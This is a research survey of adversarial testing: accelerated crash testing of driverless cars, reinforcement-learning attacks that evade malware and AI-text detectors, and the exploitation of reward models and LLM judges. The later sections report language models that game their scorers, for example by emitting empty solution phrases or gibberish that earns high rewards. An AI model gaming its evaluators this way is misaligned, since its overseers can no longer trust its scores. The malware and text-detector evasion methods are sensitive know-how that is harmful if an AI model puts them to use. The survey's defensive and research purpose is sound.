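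Feng and colleagues instead trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations more often, then corrected for having done so. Let $P(u \mid s)$ be the probability that real drivers make manoeuvre $u$ in situation $s$, and $q(u \mid s)$ the probability in the test. Each test $i$ receives the weight

$$W_i=\prod_{k}\frac{P(u_k\mid s_k)}{q(u_k\mid s_k)},$$

where $k$ runs over the time steps. The estimated crash rate after $n$ tests is

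$$\hat{P}(\text{crash})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\, I_i,$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. If real drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 opportunities and the test traffic does so once in 10, a crash caused by one such manoeuvre counts as about a thousandth of a crash. The method, known as importance sampling, gives the right answer on average as long as every crash that could happen in real traffic has some chance of happening in the test.

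A tester can also deal with unavoidable crashes by keeping them in the estimate, but counting them only as often as real drivers would cause them. The human drivers used for comparison have such crashes too.

The test traffic is hard to train because almost nothing that happens on a road affects whether there will be a crash, so ordinary reinforcement learning has to find the few informative moments among many irrelevant ones. Feng and colleagues developed dense reinforcement learning, which removes every state in which the surrounding vehicles' choices don't affect the chance of a crash in the near future, and joins the remaining states. They proved that this leaves the average direction of each learning step unchanged and reduces its random variation.

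In a preliminary experiment, the adversary controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the victim and earned a reward for every crash. The method discarded 80.5% of episodes completely and 99.3% of all time steps. PPO learned to cause more crashes when it trained on the remaining time steps, but made no progress when it trained on all of them. In one of the resulting crashes, three vehicles boxed the victim in, a kind of coordinated attack that almost never happens in real traffic.

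For the actual safety test, training penalised each crash in proportion to its weight, instead of basing the traffic's reward simply on the number of crashes. The traffic could reduce the penalty by making the same kind of crash more common in the tests. This was meant to produce an estimate that varies little from one set of tests to the next. The network set only the probability that the most threatening vehicle would make a dangerous manoeuvre. A separate calculation chose the vehicle and the manoeuvre, and all the other vehicles drove normally.

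The traffic could also lower its penalty by avoiding crashes that were hard to evaluate. When Feng and colleagues trained it on data from its own current behaviour, it learned to avoid some crashes, so the test underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that made a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time in critical situations.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the victim crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million ordinary tests, each 400 metres long, and in 3.2 of every 1,000 tests with the trained traffic. In estimating the ordinary crash rate, each crash in the trained traffic therefore counted, on average, as about one 20,000th of a crash. Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million to estimate the rate to within 30%, a speed-up of roughly 2,100. For trips of 25 kilometres, the speed-up was about 940. These figures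 leave out the computing needed to train the traffic. But a tester can reuse the traffic: without retraining, it also made testing a second driving program about 1,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

### A real car among virtual ones

Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving program. The car drove on a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and on the streets and roundabouts of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. All the other vehicles were virtual, so the car could crash repeatedly without damage. A simulator tracked the car's position and sent it the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. Software then drew those vehicles into its front camera's view. Because the car's lidar and radar had no physical vehicles to detect, these tests examined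 its decisions more than its sensors.

The estimate reached the required precision after 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity. Feng and colleagues calculate that testing in ordinary traffic would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests, which makes their method more than 100,000 times faster. This is the upper figure in their reported range of 1,000 to 100,000. But they had simplified the model of human driving for the track, because a realistic model would have required around 10,000 laps even with the speed-up. The speed-up of about 1,000 to 2,000 times in the simulations is therefore a better guide to how the method performs in realistic traffic.

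### Predicting failures instead of training an opponent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found rare failures without training an opponent. Their tester chooses only the starting conditions, such as the shape of a racetrack or a simulated humanoid's initial posture. A neural network predicts how likely the victim is to fail from each start. The tester draws many starts at random from those the victim would normally face, tries the victim on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the victim fails.

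The predictor has to be trained on examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. One humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes after only 300,000 episodes of training. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. Wang and colleagues later used early versions of KataGo in their curriculum for a similar purpose.

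In the median case, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as testing with the predictor to find a failure in a driving game, and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid. For the humanoid, the predictor cut the expected search time from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing with as many episodes as the humanoid's training used would still have had a more than 5% chance of finding no failures.

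The predictor can also speed up an estimate of the failure rate. The tester runs risky starts more often than they naturally occur, then corrects the estimate with the same kind of weights that Feng and colleagues use. If $f(x)$ is the true probability of failure from start $x$, the most efficient test multiplies the natural frequency of each start by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{f(x)}$. If one start is 100 times as risky as another, its factor is 10 times as large. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, the tester needed 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. The saving is smaller than in the search for a single failure because the tester has to cover every kind of failure.

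This approach largely avoids reckless opponents, since every start comes from the conditions that the victim would normally face. But it can't find failures that require an opponent to respond to the victim move by move, as the cyclic adversary did in Go. It also assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. A simpler version of this assumption, that the agent still fails from the same starts, can be wrong. When Uesato and colleagues retested one humanoid on all the starts from which it had fallen during training, it no longer fell from any of them, though it still fell from others.

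### A driving test for automated vehicles

The Michigan group has since built its method into a two-part test for driverless cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which treats the car as a black box. One part resembles a human driving test and covers specific skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For each case, the testers calculate how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision. They count the collision as avoidable only if records show human drivers braking at least that hard, and they exclude the case otherwise.

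A car passes a skill if it avoids a collision in every sampled case. The testers then infer that it would probably also pass similar cases they did not run. The Go results are a reason for caution about this inference, because changing one or two stones was enough to make KataGo badly misjudge a position.

The other part uses importance sampling to estimate the crash rate in a simulated town. The simulated drivers make human errors, such as briefly overlooking a nearby vehicle. The testers adjusted the frequency of these errors until the mix of crashes resembled that in police records. The simulated human crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, though the tuning makes this agreement less impressive. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) also uses crash records to make simulated collisions more realistic.

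In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, passed the tests for six of 14 skills. It collided in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and in 71% of cases where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. Its estimated crash rate was about 3 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also revealed that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

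A program that crashes every 330 miles or so would also fail quickly in ordinary simulated traffic, so this result doesn't show how much the accelerated test adds. The accelerated test would matter far more for a car about as safe as a human driver, which would crash once in about 330,000 miles. Even for Autoware, the tests took a lot of computing time. The 2025 version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that about 3,500 test episodes took 936 hours on several cloud servers.

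### Use on deployed systems

Aviation provides the clearest example of such a search contributing to a deployed safety system. Lee and colleagues were on the team that validated ACAS X, and they reported their findings to its developers while the design could still change. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. The stress tests covered prototypes rather than the final version, and they were only part of the evidence, which also included random simulations of tens of millions of encounters. The method has since spread to driving and shipping, according to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026). *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) is a recent example from shipping.

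Independent tests of commercial driverless cars have been much more limited. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving on two skills at Mcity, and it passed both. They did not estimate its crash rate and describe the track tests as a demonstration of feasibility. In 2023 the University of Michigan announced that a May Mobility shuttle, identical to those planned for Detroit, would take both parts of the examination (Michigan Engineering's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023)). A contributor from Mcity writes in an opinion piece for The Hill that several commercial systems have taken the skills test, that it exposed faults their developers had to correct, and that the crash-rate test has been proven only on open-source software.

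No American law requires such an examination. TTNews' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the federal government relies on companies to certify their own vehicles. Liu and colleagues note that Waymo was carrying passengers in ten American cities by early 2026, but there was still no systematic testing by third parties. Companies have published some information about their internal tests, but not enough for outsiders to judge how thoroughly they search for failures.

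## Malware detectors and AI-text detectors as the fixed opponent

An adversary can also train against a classifier, which makes no moves of its own. A malware detector labels a file malicious or benign, and an AI-text detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Both have real opponents, namely malware authors and people who pass off machine-written text as their own.

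### Turning a classifier into a game

The adversary begins with an input that the classifier labels correctly, such as a piece of malware. This input is the first state. Each action makes one change from a permitted set, and the altered input is the next state. The reward depends on the classifier's verdict. If $f(x)$ is the verdict on input $x$ and $y(x)$ is its true class, the adversary looks for the policy that maximizes

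$$\Pr\big(f(x_T) = \text{benign}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y(x_T) = y(x_0) = \text{malicious},$$

where $x_0$ is the original file and $x_T$ is the version the adversary ends with.

Attacking a detector is simpler in one respect than attacking a Go program, whose replies the adversary has to predict. A detector has no influence on the next state, so the attacker can know what each change does to the file and has to learn only how the detector will classify the result. An attacker with black-box access sees only the verdict. Gray-box access also provides a score, which shows whether a change helped even when the verdict stayed the same.

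The reward can also penalize attacks that take more steps. In McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' *REPLICANT* (2026), the agent decides at each step whether to change the file again or submit it. A submission that evades the detector earns $H$, the maximum number of steps, while every change and every failed submission subtracts 1. An agent that makes three changes and evades the detector on its first submission earns $H - 3$. If it submits after every change and only the third version passes, it earns $H - 5$, so it learns to avoid failed submissions.

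### Why the true class is hard to preserve

The constraint on the true class requires altered malware to remain malware, so an attacker can't evade the detector by simply deleting the harmful part. This constraint is difficult to enforce because a program breaks more easily than an image. Song, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *MAB-Malware* that a single changed byte can stop a program from working, whereas a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat.

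Many detectors first convert a file into a list of numbers, called features. An attacker with white-box access can calculate which features to change, but a working program with the resulting features may not exist. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Reinforcement learning avoids it because the agent modifies the program itself, and researchers permit only changes that should preserve the program's behaviour.

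A permitted change can still break the program. If the detector then classifies the file as benign, the experiment records a successful evasion, but the success is false because the file can no longer harm anyone and the classification is arguably correct.

With text detectors, the attacker's problem is instead to keep the text readable, since gibberish is useless to a cheat even if it passes as human writing. Rewording a passage with a language model doesn't change its true class, because a machine has still written it.

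### An agent that barely beat random changes

In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) trained an agent against a static detector, which inspects Windows programs without running them. The detector was a collection of decision trees trained on 100,000 files. It caught about 90% of malware and flagged about 1% of benign files.

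The agent could make up to ten changes to each file and earned a reward only when the detector labeled the file benign. It could make at most 50,000 changes during training. It never saw the detector's score, but it observed each file through the same kind of features that the detector used, so the researchers expected their results to somewhat overstate the agent's success.

The researchers trained a separate agent on each of four collections of malware and tested it on up to 200 new files. On a mixed collection, the agent evaded the detector with 24% of files, compared with 23% for changes chosen at random. On ransomware, the figures were 12% and 9%. In the other two collections, the agent's lead was one percentage point. The ransomware lead, the largest, amounts to about six files, or roughly one standard error, so the experiment is poor evidence that the agents had learned much. The agents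 did sometimes need fewer changes than random search.

The altered files also evaded other products. On VirusTotal, a public service that runs files through many antivirus scanners, 54 of 65 scanners flagged the typical file from the mixed collection before it was altered. That number fell to 26 after the agent's changes and to 16 after random changes. The drop is therefore stronger evidence of the scanners' weakness than of the agent's skill.

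Anderson and colleagues then retrained the detector on 1,543 altered ransomware files that had evaded it, and the agent's success rate fell from 12% to 8%. This was not an adaptive attack, because they reused the old agent without retraining it against the new detector. They also found that their editing software left distinctive marks in the files it modified, and warned that the retrained detector may have learned to recognise those marks instead of the malware.

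### Did the altered programs still work?

When Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the altered files that had evaded the detector, only eight worked properly. That result is compatible with a true share of working files from about 44% to 97%.

Song and colleagues later tested the 2018 tool's changes one at a time on 50 pieces of malware, comparing each program's behaviour before and after. Only 37% of the altered files still behaved as before. After they rewrote most of the changes more carefully, 96% did. If the evasive files in the 2018 experiment broke as often as the files in the first test, the 24% evasion rate would fall to about 9% when counting only malware that still worked. If eight in ten still worked, the figure Anderson and colleagues gave, it would be about 19%.

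*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) concluded that most attacks still failed to preserve the function of the files they modified, and that running every file to check was impractical. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) proposed testing each type of change once, before the search begins. It used benign programs for these tests because malware may behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. Testing each type of change separately saves time but could miss changes that break a program only in combination.

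Even running an altered program may not settle whether it still behaves like the original. *Tarallo* (2025) ran each original and altered program five times and found the same behaviour in 89% of cases, but some of the remaining differences may have been ordinary variation between runs. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reports that much of the earlier work on Android apps checked only whether an altered app could be repackaged or installed, which would not reveal an app that crashes as soon as it runs.

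### When learning began to help

Song and colleagues also reran the 2018 agent with learning switched off, and its evasion rate hardly changed. They attribute this to the way rewards were assigned, which gave every change in a successful sequence a share of the reward, although usually only one or two had mattered.

Their own method treats each change as a slot machine with an unknown payout. For a change with $s$ successes and $f$ failures, it draws a success rate from the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+s,\, 1+f)$, then picks the change with the highest draw. Changes with few trials have uncertain rates, so the method still tries them occasionally. After each evasion, it removes every unnecessary change and credits only the rest. This simpler learner evaded one detector with 98% of files and another with 74%, well above random choice from the same changes. The gain was smaller against three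 commercial antivirus products, at 8% to 9% for two of them and almost nothing for the third.

McFadden and colleagues found a clearer advantage for a full reinforcement learning agent. They trained it on a surrogate, a detector they built from separate data. They then allowed it 20 queries per file against the target, which returned only verdicts. They tested 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, covering seven kinds of Android malware detector.

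| Experiment | Learned agent | Random choice of the same changes |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, mixed malware (2018) | 24% | 23% |
| Windows, ransomware (2018) | 12% | 9% |
| Android, surrogate of the same kind as the target (2026) | 97% | 63% |
| Android, all combinations (2026) | 79% | 59% |

The rates from 2018 and 2026 aren't comparable, because the detectors, files and permitted changes were different. Across all the Android combinations, a tree search guided by the surrogate's scores reached only 62%, hardly better than random choice. The surrogate's scores are a poor guide when the target works differently. The Android rates depend on the changes being harmless to the apps, since the researchers calculated the effect of each change in advance instead of running every altered app.

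The learned policy transferred to the target better than the files it produced. When McFadden and colleagues submitted files that had evaded the surrogate to the target unchanged, 43% passed, compared with 79% when the agent could keep adapting each file. Part of this advantage comes from having 20 attempts instead of one, though the agent was ahead within three queries on average.

Malware that evades a classifier may still be stopped when it runs. Song and colleagues ran 30 altered ransomware files that had passed the static checks of three antivirus products. Two of the products stopped the files after they started. The third let all 30 encrypt the disk, but its online version detected every one. Detectors that judge a running program's behaviour are therefore an important second line of defence, but *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*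 (2025) used reinforcement learning to evade several classifiers of this kind.

### Retraining a malware detector

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, used an adversary to strengthen part of a commercial antivirus, a neural network that reads reports of what a program did in a sealed test environment. They define the detector's robustness by the best possible attack. If evasion earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the detector is robust with probability

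$$p = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{reward of the optimal policy}\big].$$

The optimal policy is the best response to the detector, so $p$ looks too high if the trained agent falls short of it.

Over several rounds of attack and retraining, the agent's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues say that a proper test requires an adaptive attack, in which a new agent is trained on held-out files. Running every altered program would have taken about seven years, so they edited the behaviour reports directly, following rules about what a real program could do, which took 45 hours. A defender can use this shortcut because it needs only realistic reports, while an attacker has to produce working malware.

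A success rate near zero applies only to the changes the agent was allowed to make. McFadden and colleagues retrained detectors for 15 rounds, using a new adversary in each, and reduced the success rate of an attacker with full access to the detector's scores to 10%. They then repeated the experiment using only half of the permitted changes in retraining. The attacker succeeded 9% of the time when limited to the same half, but 91% of the time with the full set. As with KataGo's rings, retraining gave little protection against attacks it had not included.

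Retraining against a stronger adversary again gave better protection. The learned agent still evaded detectors trained against a greedy attack, which always picks the change that looks best at that step, 62% of the time. Retraining also lowered ordinary accuracy. The average detector's first-month F1 score, a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms where 100 is perfect, was 80 before retraining and 75 after. Accuracy fell much further over time, and without updates the original detectors averaged 27 over three years as malware and ordinary apps changed.

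### Tuning a language model against a text detector

For text, an attacker can train the writer instead of altering each finished passage. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, had Llama-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, write two continuations of the same opening. A detector scored both, and the one it rated more human became the preferred text $y_w$, the other the rejected text $y_l$. They then tuned the model on thousands of such pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes the average of

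$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the opening, $\pi$ is the new model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the new model, compared with the original, makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to the original.

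DPO is closely related to reinforcement learning. Both train a model to maximize a reward while limiting how far it moves from its starting point, but DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons instead of generating new text during training. Nicks and colleagues also tried standard reinforcement learning on the detector's scores, and it worked much worse.

They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector usually rates the human text as more machine-like. The first three detectors in the table are public and the others are commercial.

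| Detector | Original model | Model tuned against this detector | Model tuned against RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Log probability | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Originality | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Winston | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Sapling | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Whether evasion transferred between detectors depended on how similar they were. Tuning against RoBERTa-large, a network trained to recognise machine text, also defeated Originality, which uses a similar network. It had no effect on DetectGPT, which measures how much less probable a text becomes after slight rewording. Tuning against the hardest detectors to beat usually transferred best, perhaps because those detectors rely on features that any accurate detector would use. This pattern comes from only a few detectors, and DetectGPT doesn't fit it.

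AUROC understates the practical effect, because a school can tolerate very few false accusations. In a test on creative writing, Originality, set to flag 1% of human texts, caught 89% of another small model's stories. After two hours of tuning the model, Originality caught 32%, and after a second round it caught 23%. For the commercial detectors in the study, collecting enough scores for an attack typically cost less than $150.

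The attack reduced text quality somewhat. Human judges preferred the original Llama-2's texts to those of the version tuned against Originality 61% of the time. With a very small $\beta$, a model tuned against the detector GPTZero lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.06 but wrote nonsense. Reward models can be exploited in a similar way.

Nicks and colleagues argue against using AI-text detectors at all, since anyone could repeat their attack on a new one. They discuss countermeasures, such as restricting access or returning only a verdict, but did not test them or retrain a detector against their attack. Their results show that fixed detectors are easy to beat, but leave open whether a provider could keep up by regularly updating its detector.

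### Text detectors in 2026

Later attacks have mostly confirmed that detectors are fragile. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), preference tuning lowered detectors' performance by 5 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the type of text. *StealthRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that rewrites text to evade several detectors at once. At a 1% false-alarm rate, four detectors caught only 2.4% of the rewritten texts on average, and the attack transferred well to two detectors not used in training.

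*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes a model that learned to evade a single surrogate detector. Its success against that detector did not reliably carry over to unseen tests, and the model did not reliably produce human-like prose.

Most of these evaluations alter only the machine-written text. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, note that people also run their own writing through grammar checkers and formatting tools. When they altered human and machine-written text in the same ways, some apparent gains in detection turned out to be sharp declines. The length of a text and the model that wrote it affected detectors more than any attack did, and false accusations were concentrated among short texts. A detector's verdict is therefore weak evidence against a student, whether or not anyone has tried to evade the detector.

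### What the defender gains

A trained adversary produces thousands of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and defenders can sort them by the changes that caused the error. *MERLIN* (2022) uses this approach to produce a vulnerability report listing the changes that work best against a given detector.

Song and colleagues also looked for the feature responsible for each evasion. They replaced every remaining change to the file with a smaller one that affected fewer features, then checked whether the file still evaded detection. For some files, altering a single byte was enough to evade a commercial product, which suggests that the product had matched the exact file instead of recognising anything harmful in it. Such small changes had little effect on the two machine-learning detectors, but these detectors were easier to evade overall because they relied on the general statistics of a file's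 contents. Engineers can act on these findings, though Song and colleagues warn that ignoring a fragile feature may make a detector less accurate.

The search also measures how many queries an attacker needs to evade the detector. In McFadden and colleagues' tests, the learned agent used 7.4 queries per file on average, or 3.6 when its surrogate was of the same kind as the target. A defender could repeat the measurement after each update to see whether the number has risen. The defender might also notice an attacker who needs hundreds of queries, but would be unlikely to notice one who needs four.

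### When reinforcement learning is worth its cost

Gradient attacks are usually the natural choice when the attacker can read the classifier's weights and change the input freely, as with images. The gradient shows how each pixel affects the score, so the attacker doesn't need to learn this by trial and error. Some gradient methods also work on programs, as *Tarallo* shows, but the attacker then has to turn the calculated change into a working file.

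Random search can be a strong attack, and it needs neither the target's weights nor a trained attacker. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) changed randomly placed squares of an image and kept the changes that helped the attack. This sometimes beat gradient-based attacks on standard tests. Attackers can also succeed against deployed systems without training an agent. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how changing a few bytes could fool a neural network that Gmail uses as part of its malware detection. Fairly simple defences then made the network 75% more robust.

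Reinforcement learning takes more work at the start, because the agent has to practise before it is useful. Anderson and colleagues used 50,000 changes for training, enough for random search to make ten changes to each of 5,000 files. That was too many for an improvement of one to three percentage points. Training makes more sense when the attacker has many inputs to alter and can make few queries for each, because the same policy works on all of them. It is also more useful when the best next change depends on the earlier ones. Song and colleagues found that this was rarely so for their Windows files, where a method that ignored the order of changes did better than a tree search.

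A tester can check whether learning helps by running random search with the same permitted changes and the same number of queries. Without that comparison, a high evasion rate may only mean that the detector is weak or the permitted changes are powerful.

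## Reward models and automated judges

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train a language model to earn high scores from a second, fixed model. This training reinforces any output that scores well, including output that exploits the scorer's mistakes, so the language model can learn to attack the scorer even when nobody intends it to. The scorer is then a fixed opponent in the same sense as a malware detector. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes the model in training as an adversary for this reason.

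### Learning from a learned score

The most common scorer is a reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a network $R$ learns to predict their choices by minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and, as in DPO, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then freezes $R$ and trains the language model $\pi$ to maximize

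$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Without it, the optimal policy would be a best response to the reward model, producing whatever text the reward model scores highest, whether or not people like it.

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a training run in which the judge had a reference solution to compare with each answer. The model in training still ended up producing only short phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, with no solution after them, and the judge consistently rewarded them.

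### Over-optimization

Training against a scorer usually helps at first and does harm later, an effect called over-optimization. Measuring it requires a great many human judgements. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a language model against each proxy.

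They did this with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The proxy's scores kept rising, but the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

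The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight above. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimization. A larger language model gained less from the training but did not exploit the proxy noticeably more. In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

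Random noise in the proxy would not explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Moving from responses 2 points above average on the proxy to responses 4 points above would then raise the expected gold score from 1 point above average to 2. Choosing higher proxy scores would improve responses by less than the proxy indicated, but would not make them worse on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

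Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their simplified model, the average gain in gold reward is at most

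$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, allowing the model to move further cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimization.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If it were strictly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well (an $R^2$ of 0.990, against 0.992), so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

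### Training an adversary on purpose

Over-optimization is an inefficient way to find a reward model's errors. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a language model specifically to find responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. With $R_1$ as the target and $R_2$ as the second scorer, the adversary's reward is

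$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the original model's responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so the adversary gained more from lowering the second score than from raising the first. In a test with a simulated gold model, the success rate fell from 93% to 16% when the two scores had equal weight, and to zero when the threshold was removed.

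The researchers attacked three leading reward models. They counted an attack as successful if the target scored the adversarial response above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. Human judges, who did not know which method had produced each response, compared 50 pairs per method. The baselines were TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, and a language model trained against the target for three times the best number of steps.

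| Target | TextFooler (human judges) | Over-optimized model (human judges) | Adversary (human judges) | Adversary (DeepSeek-R1 as judge) | Adversary (Llama 405B as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model gave them to text without punctuation. Attacks found on one model worked weakly or not at all on the others, so a developer would need to search each reward model separately for weaknesses.

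To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs of responses to its training data. Each pair had an ordinary response as the preferred one and an adversarial response as the rejected one. They then retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Language models could be trained against the repaired reward model for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined, although their best quality improved only slightly. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

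This repair held up better than KataGo's, which failed against new adversaries even after nine rounds. But every round used the same kind of search. Tamber and colleagues found that training a scorer against one type of attack often gave little protection against others, while combining several types worked better and also reduced over-optimization in RLHF.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) extended the search beyond readable text. They scrambled the adversary's output before the reward model scored it, and trained the adversary on the scores alone. Their main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. In the more successful version of the attack, all 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, averaging 43.8 against 17.5. Random gibberish averaged −3.4 and never scored higher than GPT-5's answers.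 Like the randomly moving opponents in the robot games, this control shows that strange input alone isn't enough to make the reward model fail.

Zhang and colleagues had switched off the KL penalty, which keeps a model's output close to ordinary language. With the penalty on, the model would be unlikely to produce such text. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) makes a similar objection to gradient attacks on judges, which produce strings that no model would write in normal training. It instead studied what a model discovers without being given an attack, and the model still learned to exploit the judge.

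### Searching without reinforcement learning

A reward model can also guide the search for its own errors. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, call their method REFORM. The search uses no reinforcement learning. To find bad responses with high scores, they first train a language model on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write responses people would reject. At each step, this model proposes its five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), and the search picks

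$$\arg\max_{v}\ \big[\, r(x, y_{<i}, v) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for the text so far with token $v$ added, and $\pi^-$ is the model with reversed preferences. The second term keeps the text readable. To find good responses with low scores, they start from a well-behaved model and steer it towards low scores instead.

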